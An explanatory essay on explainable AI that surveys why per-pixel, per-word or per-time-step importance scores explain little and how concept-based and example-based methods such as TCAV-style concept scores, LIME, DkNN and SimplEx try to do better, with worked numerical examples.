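# Explaining models whose inputs have no human meaning: similar examples and concepts for images, text and time series

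## Why does an importance score for each pixel, word or time step explain so little?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that looks for ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. Its most familiar product is a list of importance scores, one for each number in the input. That list is enough for some models, but usually not for models of images, text and sensor readings. Researchers have developed two main alternatives: explanations that point to known cases the model treats as similar, and explanations built from concepts, meaning properties such as "striped" that a person can recognise.

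Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of stroke from twenty measurements, and an explanation shows that blood pressure contributed +0.3 to the result. A doctor can check that against what she knows. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a real case. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively, so fewer of them had died in the training data. Using the model unchanged would have put asthmatics in danger. People caught the error because they understood what the asthma input meant.

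Now suppose the explanation is "pixel 40,112 contributed +0.3". The arithmetic is the same, but readers have no expectation to check the number against, because pixel 40,112 falls on a cat's ear in one photograph and on a patch of sky in the next.

### From input to output, and back again

A neural network receives a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels as 196,608 numbers, or input dimensions. The first part of the network, the feature extractor, turns them into a latent representation, a vector of internal activations. The last part, the prediction head, turns that vector into the output, such as a score for "cat". Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write this as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is the extractor and h is the head. An analyst can split the network into these two parts at any layer.

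The entries of the latent representation have no human meaning either. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using two vector spaces, the model's space, spanned by pixels and activations, and a human space, spanned by concepts. An interpretation is a function from the model's space to the human space.

Feature attribution skips that translation and gives each input dimension a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one dimension changes by a tiny amount. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline such as an all-black image, adds up the gradients on the straight path from there to the real image, and multiplies by the difference between the two images. SHAP, another widely used method, averages what a dimension adds to the output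 over many subsets of the other dimensions. Drawn over an image, the scores form a saliency map, or heatmap.

A saliency map is a local explanation because it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or over all inputs. Kim and colleagues illustrate the gap with two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter on one map than on the other. To judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", an analyst would have to go through the maps one by one and form an impression.

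Saliency maps are also post-hoc, meaning that people compute them for a model that already exists. The alternative is a model that people can follow by design, which Sankaran calls a glass box. His standard example is a linear model with few nonzero coefficients, where a reader can redo the prediction by hand. Post-hoc methods spare the owner of a working model from building a new one, but unlike glass boxes, they leave doubt about whether the explanation matches what the model does.

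### Where, but not what

Even a perfect map may not show whether a model uses colour or shape. For example, two models might both label a picture of a red ball on a grey floor "ball", one because of the red colour and the other because of the round outline. Both depend on the ball's pixels and not on the floor's, so both can give the same map, a bright disc on a dark background. The shape model's map will sometimes be brighter along the rim, but real maps are noisy, and the rim is also where the red begins, so a bright rim could come from the colour model too.

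An importance map gives one number for each location, so it can't show whether the model used the colour, outline, texture or gloss found there. Yeh and colleagues make the more general point that pixel weights can only show which parts of one particular image matter to the model. Users have a different kind of question, such as whether the concept "woman" mattered when a model predicted "doctor", an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

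### The caption experiment

A map should do better when two cues lie in different places. Kim and colleagues created such a case by captioning pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it was using the object. All four relied mostly on the object for cabs, but for cucumbers the cue they relied on varied with the share of wrong captions in training.

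Next they recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them saliency maps for two of the networks. Each person did six tasks on a single network, covering three classes and two kinds of map (Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image). In each task, the person looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were to the model on a ten-point scale, and reported how confident they were. The maps conveyed the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right cue, the other kind did not.

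The 52% figure is often misreported. Yeh and colleagues write that 52% of users found the right cue from saliency maps, and that users almost always found it from concept scores, which measure how strongly a named concept influences the prediction of a class. Kim co-wrote both papers, but the original supports neither statement. The 52% is a share of judgements, not of people, and the participants saw only saliency maps. The researchers did compute concept scores for the same networks, and these closely matched the accuracy test. This is decent evidence that the scores tracked the networks, but the study did not test what people can learn from them.

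The study was small, with fifty crowd workers, two networks and two map types, and it can't show whether the maps were bad or the workers misread good ones. Still, the task was easy because the caption and the cab occupy different pixels, and the result was close to chance.

### Maps that ignore the model

Importance scores may explain so little partly because some importance maps barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this dependence. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputes the map each time. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

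Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed. The failed methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data.

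Integrated Gradients fell in between. With many layers randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, but randomisation had scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original signed map had dropped to about zero. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by the input, so the picture shows through. This will mislead people who judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

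Researchers still run the check on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for an image classifier meant to be interpretable patch by patch. But a method can pass and still explain little. The gradient passes, for example, yet it cannot separate the ball's redness from its roundness.

### What a score of +0.3 does not imply

The blood-pressure score has its own problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each dimension, a dimension's score depends on that dimension's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

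Take a model of that additive kind, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). The two properties then fix the score of dimension j completely:

score of j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

Suppose the score for blood pressure is +0.3. This means only that the function's value for the patient is 0.3 above its average over the baseline. The function may be rising, falling or flat at the patient's blood pressure, because changing it far from that point can produce the same average. So a positive score does not imply that higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores blood pressure.

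Bilodeau and colleagues proved this as a theorem. For any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", there are two models that behave in these two ways and receive the same score. A test based on the score alone therefore satisfies specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so it is no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

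This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks. The same researchers tested this on eight datasets, retraining ten networks for each and raising and lowering single features to see how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing throughout. On simple tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method described below) could beat them. On images, all five were comparable to guessing. The image test was harsh because it measured the effect of individual pixels, which hardly anyone needs to know. The researchers advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs.

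*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) disputes how much the theorem shows. It says the theorem concerns complicated models, whereas a single group of correlated features is enough to make feature attribution fail on extremely simple functions. The description of the theorem is a little unfair, since the counterexamples in its proof are also simple. The point about correlation matters more for images, where neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble each other. A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), similarly argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

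### Grouping pixels into segments

Grouping is an older idea, and its best-known form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. Sokol and Flach (2024) examine its components in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*. An algorithm first cuts the image into segments of adjoining pixels and represents it as a row of ones, one per segment. LIME then makes many copies of this row, sets random ones to zero in each, hides the matching segments of the image, and runs the model on the result. Finally, it fits a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from the ones and zeros, and each coefficient becomes its segment's score. For text, words take the place of segments.

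"The dog's head contributed +0.3" is certainly better than a pixel number. But the score now depends on two choices that have nothing to do with the model. One is how to hide a segment. An image classifier cannot accept missing pixels, so something has to fill the hole, and LIME uses the segment's own average colour. Sokol and Flach show what that does to a photograph which a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They hid ten of its eleven segments:

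| Fill for the hidden segments | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
| Average colour of each segment | 78% |
| A random colour for each segment | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

Filling the hidden segments with their average colours only blurs the picture, and the classifier still recognises the dog. An explainer that uses this fill would therefore give the hidden segments low importance scores. Black works better here, although the outlines of the visible segments remain. No one has established that any colour is neutral for a given model, and blue, for example, may suggest sky or water.

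The other choice is how finely to divide the input. Sokol and Flach divided ImageNet photographs into between 5 and 40 segments and hid random subsets of them. Filling the hidden segments with their average colour removed less information than any other fill, and the gap widened as the segments shrank, because small segments are already nearly uniform. They use this to question a famous demonstration of LIME, which found that a model distinguished wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. The model may well have relied on snow, but replacing a patch of snow with its average colour is a poor test of this, because the off-white patch still looks like snow.

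The segments also don't have to match anything a person would name, because the algorithm follows edges and colours. Even a segment that covers the dog's head exactly includes both fur colour and ear shape, just as the ball was both red and round, so a single score can't separate them.

### Words and time steps

Text is easier in some ways, because a word already means something on its own. A reader who sees "filthy" highlighted in a hotel review understands why the model called the review negative. Sokol and Flach point out that words can also be removed entirely, because text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths and nothing has to fill the gap. But a separate score for each word misses context, such as the difference between "good" in "good breakfast" and in "not good". Scoring short runs of neighbouring words recovers some of that context. Many language models also split words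 into fragments, which someone has to rejoin before the scores are readable.

A single time step means almost nothing by itself. A cardiologist learns very little from one voltage in a heartbeat trace, because she reads the shape of the wave. Sankaran's simulated dataset has the same property. It gives the abundance of 144 species of gut microbe at 50 points in time for each of 500 people, or 7,200 numbers per person. Some species rise, some decline and some bloom briefly, and whether a person counts as healthy or diseased depends on the mixture of these curves. From a score for species 31 on day 17, a reader can't tell whether the model picked up a rise or a bloom, because that day is part of both. Time steps are also harder to group than text, because a curve has no spaces to mark where one unit ends. Hiding part of a curve by setting it to zero is a problem too, because a run of zeros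 is a possible reading, and in a heartbeat trace it would be alarming.

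## What makes an explanation meaningful when the inputs are not?

Similar cases and concepts change the vocabulary of an explanation more than image segments do. They replace input dimensions with units people already use to explain things to each other, as in "she looks like the patient we had in March" or "it has stripes".

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A chunk can be a raw feature, a derived feature that means something to the user (such as "chair" for a collection of pixels), or a prototype, an example that stands for a class or group. Because a prototype contains much more information than a feature, they leave open whether people can handle as many prototypes as features at once.

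### Defining the two vocabularies

Researchers use the word "concept" for very different things. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found four meanings in the literature: attributes that people define in advance, such as "beak"; clusters of inputs that a network treats alike; prototypes; and phrases from a description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, cover all four by defining a concept as a function c that assigns each input x a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). To find a concept inside a trained model, researchers look for a function e that computes it from the latent representation, so that c(x) = e(φ(x)), where φ is the model's feature extractor.

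Defining a concept as a function from images to numbers between 0 and 1 does not guarantee that it means anything to a person. The brightness of pixel 40,112, divided by 255, fits this definition. So does an image's similarity to one particular photograph, so concepts and examples are less distinct than their names suggest.

An example-based explanation is a set of known cases with weights, {(x₁, w₁), …, (xₖ, wₖ)}. The weights can express how close each case is to the input in latent space or how much it influenced the model during training, which are quite different claims. In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar use the term for explanations based on similarity, and note that the reader must still work out why the model treats two cases as similar.

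If a classifier labels a red ball "ball" and the explanation consists of three other red balls, the reader can't tell whether colour or shape mattered. A red cube among the three would suggest that colour mattered, but the explanation can include one only if the corpus, the set of cases to choose from, contains one.

A concept-based explanation uses a concept people understand, such as "red", but someone has to supply that concept, usually by collecting images that show it. "Red" then means whatever those images have in common. Imrie and colleagues add that finding a concept in a model's latent representations does not show how much it influenced the prediction.

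### Four requirements

An explanation that uses similar examples or concepts has to meet four requirements. People must recognise the examples or concepts. The model must actually use them (faithfulness). Together, they must account for the model's output (completeness). Finally, people must be able to do something with the explanation, such as predict what the model will do (simulatability) or discover a bias.

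Completeness is the easiest of these to put into a formula. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures how much of a model's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. A small network maps the scores back into latent space, and the model's own prediction head does the rest:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of model − chance)

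Suppose there are ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. If the model is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concept scores alone are right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75.

This score compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the model's outputs. A set of concepts could match the model's 90% accuracy, and so score a perfect 1, yet disagree with the model on up to a fifth of the images because it makes its mistakes on different ones. Kůr and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the model's outputs and those of the best possible prediction head attached to the concepts. Both measures differ from completeness in SHAP, which only requires the SHAP scores to add up to the right total.

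None of the four requirements implies another, and a few invented explanations of a zebra classifier show most of this.

Suppose an engineer explains a model's output by printing all 2,048 entries of the latent representation. This explanation is faithful and complete because the prediction head uses only these numbers, but nobody can read it or use it.

People learn nothing about a model from an explanation that only restates its output. Suppose the explanation is the single concept "looks like a zebra". Everyone understands it, and it recovers the output almost perfectly, so a person told that it applies could predict the label, but they still wouldn't know anything more about the model. Examples can fail in the same way if the corpus contains the photograph being explained, because the most similar case is then the photograph itself.

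A third explanation lists stripes, hooves and a mane, but the classifier relies on savannah grass. In ordinary photographs zebras have all three features and stand on grass, so the list recovers nearly every output and helps a person predict most of them. The explanation is still false, and a person who believes it will mispredict the output for a zebra in a stable. The completeness score does not reveal this error because it only measures whether the concepts carry enough information to recover the output. The latent representation may well encode stripes even if the prediction head ignores them.

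Faithful concepts can also be badly incomplete. The 2019 paper uses a model whose output is the exclusive-or of several yes-or-no concepts, meaning it outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are present. If there are four concepts, each present half the time and independently of the rest, a person who knows three of them can only guess the output, even though the model uses all four. Real cases are usually milder. Yeh and colleagues warn that several concepts may each be slightly related to a prediction while the main one remains undiscovered.

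An incomplete explanation can still be very useful. The asthma effect accounted for a small part of the pneumonia model's predictions, but finding it may have saved lives. A faithful and complete list of 4,000 named concepts with their exact weights could still be useless to a doctor with two minutes at a bedside. Sankaran similarly criticizes simulatability for not counting the user's effort. Even a linear model becomes unwieldy when it has many nonzero coefficients.

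Which explanation is useful also depends on who is asking. In the healthcare examples of Imrie and colleagues, a clinician wants to know which previous patients this one resembles, a regulator wants to know whether the model respects established medical concepts, and a patient wants to know what they could change to get a different prediction. Similar cases suit the clinician's question and concepts suit the regulator's, but the patient needs to know how the prediction would change if something about their case were different.

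### Why this rather than that?

Even a complete list of concepts may not answer the question someone asked. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy and concluded that people who ask why P happened want to know why it happened instead of some other event Q. Q is called the foil, and people often leave it unsaid.

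Miller illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of insects, spiders and similar animals. An explanation of why an image is classified as a spider rather than a beetle can cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. Leg count doesn't explain why another image is classified as a fly rather than a beetle, because in his simplified table both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger. They differ only in their number of eyes, so the explanation should cite only that, however much the other features contributed to the classification as a fly.

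*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an everyday example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank at all, but not why he chose water over tea. The paper warns that choosing the foil for a classifier is not trivial, since a model with 1,000 classes has 999 possible foils for every prediction. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) observes that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?", so the second-ranked class is probably a sensible default.

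Both kinds of explanation can contrast the predicted class with an alternative, called the foil. A concept-based method can limit its explanation to concepts that favour one class over the other, such as stripes, which favour zebra over horse. An example-based method can show the zebra most similar to the input next to the most similar horse.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts anyway. The practical advice holds even if he is right, because it requires only that people often ask contrastive questions.

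Miller's second finding is harder to reconcile with completeness. People rarely expect an explanation to give the whole cause of an event, and they select one or two causes from very many. A method can accommodate this by computing a complete account and showing only the part that answers the question. But someone has to choose that part, and a poor choice can mislead even when everything shown is true.

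### Which requirements can researchers test without people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, real users do their real task with the help of the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The baseline should be how well explanations from other people help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do, like the caption experiment with saliency maps. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a numerical proxy instead of people.

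A proxy can measure completeness, and experiments on the model can test faithfulness by altering a concept and checking whether the output changes. But whether people recognise the units or can use them has to be tested with people. Kůr and colleagues, who prove bounds on the completeness of discovered concepts, state that their guarantees do not establish that anyone can understand the concepts or use them to predict the model's behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation.

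The choice of human task matters too. They suggest three:

- People see two explanations and choose the better one.
- People see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output (forward simulation).
- People see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).

The false explanation, "stripes, hooves and mane", would probably beat the true one, "grass", in the first test because it sounds more sensible. It would also do well in the second test if the photographs were ordinary. The third test should show that it is false, because people would propose removing the stripes and the model would still output "zebra". The explanation "looks like a zebra" also fails the third test, since people can't tell from it what to change.

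### Whose vocabulary?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the assumption behind everything so far, that a concept worth reporting already has a human name or could easily get one. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that look shared differ on closer inspection.

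Their best evidence comes from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflects a general idea people don't yet understand. In chess, researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters, all world title holders.

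Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people need neologisms, new words for what machines have learned. A good word is specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. The full latent vector is too specific, and "looks like a zebra" is too general. New words should also reduce confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found that a single activation in a network tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Readers who see the familiar word "sentiment" may assume that the network's category matches theirs, and a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't.

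However, a new label explains nothing by itself. Telling a reader that an answer scored 0.9 on "sentiment-M" is no more helpful than referring them to pixel 40,112. Hewitt and colleagues concede that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that neologisms do not solve the faithfulness problem.

Their only experiment in learning a concept from a machine is weak support. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the word on pairs of Gemma's answers, one that Gemma had rated highly and one it had rated poorly, so that the word would mean "good" as Gemma rates it. Gemma then gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers to prompts asking for "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those asking for "extremely not good". It gives most answers a 4. The researchers learned that the word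 produced effusive prose and that its negation could produce a refusal, which they could easily describe in English.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven properties of answers, such as "short" or "flattering". To test English descriptions directly, they asked the model to describe each word, then put the description in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way, and the first synonym the model offered moved it only 25%. The description clearly failed for one property, overusing "like", where the new word reached 103% and the description reached 32%.

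In most of these cases, ordinary language works nearly as well as new words, as long as descriptions can be longer than one word. But all seven properties were already human concepts, so the experiment can't show whether English would be adequate for something like move 37.

The same experiments also gave a reason not to assume that a model uses English words with their usual meanings. When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. English speakers would not guess that "lack" means "brief", yet they can use it to control both models, so usefulness does not imply recognisability either.

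A deeper weakness of explanations in existing words is that they can only confirm or reject concepts someone thought to list. If a model relies on an unnamed feature that often occurs with stripes, a test for "stripes" may respond to that feature, and the result will look like evidence that the model relies on stripes. Completeness offers a partial check. The 2019 paper suggests that it can help show how much of what a network has learned may not be understandable to people. However, a low score is ambiguous because the list may just lack a familiar concept such as "grass".

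Some expect the disagreement to disappear as larger models come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap should widen, because models that outperform people will know things that people don't. That seems right for chess and Go, but it is less clear for a model that only has to recognise zebras.

Even a new word has to connect with something its reader already knows. Sankaran holds that latent variables are interpretable only if people can relate them to existing knowledge, and Hewitt and colleagues want new words for concepts just beyond what a person currently understands. They also give each word its meaning by training on examples, and a person who meets an unnamed concept will probably need examples too. A grandmaster studying AlphaZero has more reason to learn new words than a regulator who wants to know whether a model relies on race, because the regulator needs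 to test a concept that already has a name.

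## How can similar cases explain a prediction?

An explanation by similar cases shows known cases next to the new one for the reader to compare, so nobody has to put what the model has learned into words. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes the reasoning that a new case with nearly the same attributes as a known one should have nearly the same prediction, and perhaps the same true outcome. A reader with several known cases can average their outcomes and give the closest ones the most weight, but someone first has to decide how to measure closeness.

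### Why not compare the raw inputs?

Two photographs of the same object can differ greatly under the obvious measure, the sum of squared differences between their pixels. If a red ball on a grey floor is moved to the other side of the frame, the new photograph differs from the old one in two places, where the ball was and where it is now, but from a photograph of the bare floor in only one. By this measure, the new photograph is therefore closer to the empty floor than to the old photograph of the ball. The measure also doesn't depend on the model, so it gives the same neighbours for every model, even one with random weights.

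Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on images, text and tables. They first checked whether a measure ranks the training examples differently once the network's weights are random. Then they checked whether the nearest training example belongs to the class that the model predicted. Finally, they merged the original classes at random into two broad ones, trained models on those, and checked whether the nearest example came from the same original class as the input. For example, if a model classifies a cat as an "animal" and the nearest example is a frog, the measure fails this test.

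| What the measure compares | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (distance) | No | 62% | 64% |
| Last hidden layer (distance) | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| All hidden layers (distance) | Not on every dataset | 85% | 69% |
| Training gradients (cosine) | Yes | Over 99% | 75% |

Comparing latent representations clearly helps find examples with the same class label, but comparing last hidden layers is no better than comparing raw inputs at finding examples from the same original class, such as another cat for a cat. A separate check found that the networks still encoded the original classes, so the nearest neighbour often missed a distinction that the model had learned.

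The gradient measure compares how two examples would change the model's weights in training, so it is related to the influence methods in the next section. Hanawa and colleagues attribute its near-perfect class score largely to a term that depends on the examples' labels.

### Neighbours at every layer

In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a prediction by finding the training examples that produce the most similar output in a network's single hidden layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN; Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended this idea to every layer of a deep network. DkNN stores each layer's output for all training examples. For a new input, it finds the k training examples with the most similar output at each layer, measuring similarity by the angle between the vectors. For each candidate label, it then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different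 label.

DkNN checks whether that count is high by comparing it with the counts for labelled examples held out from training. Suppose a network has four layers and DkNN finds 75 neighbours at each, 300 in all, of which 12 are not pandas. If 60% of the held-out images have at least 12 neighbours that disagree with their true label, "panda" gets a value of 60%. The label with the highest value becomes the prediction, and that value is its credibility.

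Low credibility is a useful warning that an input is unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave letters to a model trained on handwritten digits, the network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%, but DkNN's credibility averaged 6%. For a model trained on house numbers and given pictures of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. The method also found mislabelled test images, because their neighbours strongly supported a different label.

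DkNN makes its own predictions from the neighbours. On three datasets its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's, but the two can still disagree on a given image, and when they do, the neighbours don't explain the network's answer.

The neighbours also change from layer to layer. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) looked up the neighbours of a blue car at different layers of an image classifier. Early layers returned pictures with the same blue and white colouring, middle layers returned cars with similar hoods and headlights, and the last layers returned some vehicles that looked quite different. Predictions from the neighbours were as accurate as the network's at layers 16 and 19, but much less accurate at layer 15. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of neighbours, and Dong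 and colleagues leave a rule for choosing the layer to future work.

### Rebuilding a case from a mixture

If a new case's nearest neighbours all lie on one side of it, their average is a poor substitute for it. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which looks for the mixture of known cases that best rebuilds the new case's latent representation. The user chooses these known cases, which are called the corpus.

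SimplEx assumes that the prediction head is linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the latent entries. Most classifiers qualify if one takes their class scores before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. With φ for the feature extractor, h for the head, and weights w that add up to one, linearity means that

h(w₁φ(x₁) + … + wₙφ(xₙ)) = w₁h(φ(x₁)) + … + wₙh(φ(xₙ))

The same weights therefore mix the latent representations and the outputs. They would not work on raw inputs, because an even mixture of two photographs is a double exposure, and a network could give that any score. The assumption limits SimplEx to the last hidden layer. In Hanawa's test, the nearest example in that layer usually had the right class but often the wrong original class.

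Suppose a model's latent representation of a patient has two entries, a and b, and its head computes the patient's risk score as 2a + b. The corpus contains three former patients, and a new patient has the representation (1, 2).

| Corpus patient | Latent representation | Score | Weight for the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | (4, 0) | 8 | 0.25 |
| Cal | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.5 |

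The mixture is 0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (1, 2), the new patient's exact values. The mixture's score is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and the model also gives the patient 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. Averaging the two nearest neighbours, Ann and Cal, gives (0, 2) and a score of 2.

Weights cannot be negative, so mixtures of the three patients fill only the triangle between them, called their convex hull. A second new patient, at (3, 3), lies outside it. The nearest mixture is half Ben and half Cal, at (2, 2). Its distance from the new patient, √2 or about 1.41, is the residual. The mixture has a score of 6, but the model gives the new patient 9.

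The error in the mixture's score is at most the residual times the steepest rate at which the head's score changes with distance. Here that rate is √5, or about 2.24, which gives a limit of 3.16. The actual error is 3. A large residual does not imply a large error, only that no mixture of corpus examples closely matches the case. For example, the nearest mixture to a patient at (5, −2) is Ben alone, at a distance of 2.24, but both have a score of 8, so the error is zero.

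### Which features of the known cases matter?

The weights show that Cal matters most, but not why. SimplEx also scores each feature of each corpus case, using what Crabbé and colleagues call the integrated Jacobian. The integrated Jacobian extends Integrated Gradients from the model's output to the whole latent representation.

The calculation again follows a straight line from a baseline input (for patients, one with average values) to the corpus case, but it records how each feature shifts the latent representation on the way:

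shift from feature i = (corpus value − baseline value) × average of ∂φ/∂xᵢ along the line

The result is a vector in latent space. SimplEx then measures how far this vector extends in the direction from the baseline to the new case, as a fraction of the distance between them. A positive value means that the feature moves the corpus case towards the new case, and a negative value means that the feature moves it away.

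Suppose the baseline's representation is (0, 0) and Cal has two features, age and PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. PSA shifts him by (1, 3) and age by (−1, 1), which puts him at (0, 4). The first new patient is at (1, 2). Along the line from the baseline to that patient, PSA shifts Cal by (1 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.4 times the distance between the baseline and the patient, and age shifts him by (−1 + 2)/5 = 0.2 times that distance. Multiplying by Cal's weight of 0.5 gives contributions of 0.7 and 0.1. Ben's features contribute 0.2 in total and Ann's add up to zero, so the contributions sum to 1, as they always do when the mixture is exact.

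A doctor can use this by looking up the new patient's PSA and comparing it with Cal's. She has to make that comparison herself, because the calculation uses the new patient's latent representation but none of his features.

### How well do the mixtures fit?

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on two models. One predicted death from prostate cancer using American patient records, with a corpus of 100 patients, and the other recognised handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. They measured the fit of the reconstructions with R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always using the average, and negative for anything worse.

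SimplEx reached an R² close to 1 for both latent representations and outputs with about five corpus members. Averages of nearest neighbours fitted less well, improving over the first few neighbours and then getting steadily worse as irrelevant cases were added. SimplEx had an advantage in latent space because it chooses its weights to minimise the error that R² measures, so the small number of cases it needed is more informative than its better fit.

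The third competitor was the representer theorem, which expresses a prediction as a sum over the training examples. Its R² for outputs was about −7 on the digits and about −66 million on the cancer data. The theorem requires the whole training set and a model trained to an exact stationary point of its loss, but this test used a random subset and an ordinary network. Crabbé and colleagues give both as likely reasons for the failure, so the figures are weak evidence against the theorem itself.

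They also tested whether a large residual can warn that an input is unlike the corpus. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, and sorted all 200 by their residual from a corpus of American patients. The British patients tended to have larger residuals, and SimplEx separated the groups more reliably than nearest neighbours did. The methods did about equally well at spotting handwritten letters among digits.

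### Whose cases?

The corpus doesn't have to come from the training data, which the user may not have. A doctor can build it from patients she has treated. A heavily weighted case may therefore not have been in the training data, so its weight doesn't measure how much it influenced the model.

A different corpus can also support a different conclusion. Crabbé and colleagues describe a British patient whom the American model misclassified. With 1,000 American patients as the corpus, SimplEx relates him to patients with very similar features, all of whom the model classified correctly, so an American doctor would probably trust the prediction. With 1,000 British patients as the corpus, the patient with the largest weight is one the model misclassified, so a British doctor would doubt it. Crabbé and colleagues argue that only the British corpus matters for a British patient. That is sensible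 here, but users will not always know whether to group patients by country, age or hospital. This is also one of two cases they chose as illustrations, so it does not show how often a mixture reveals an error.

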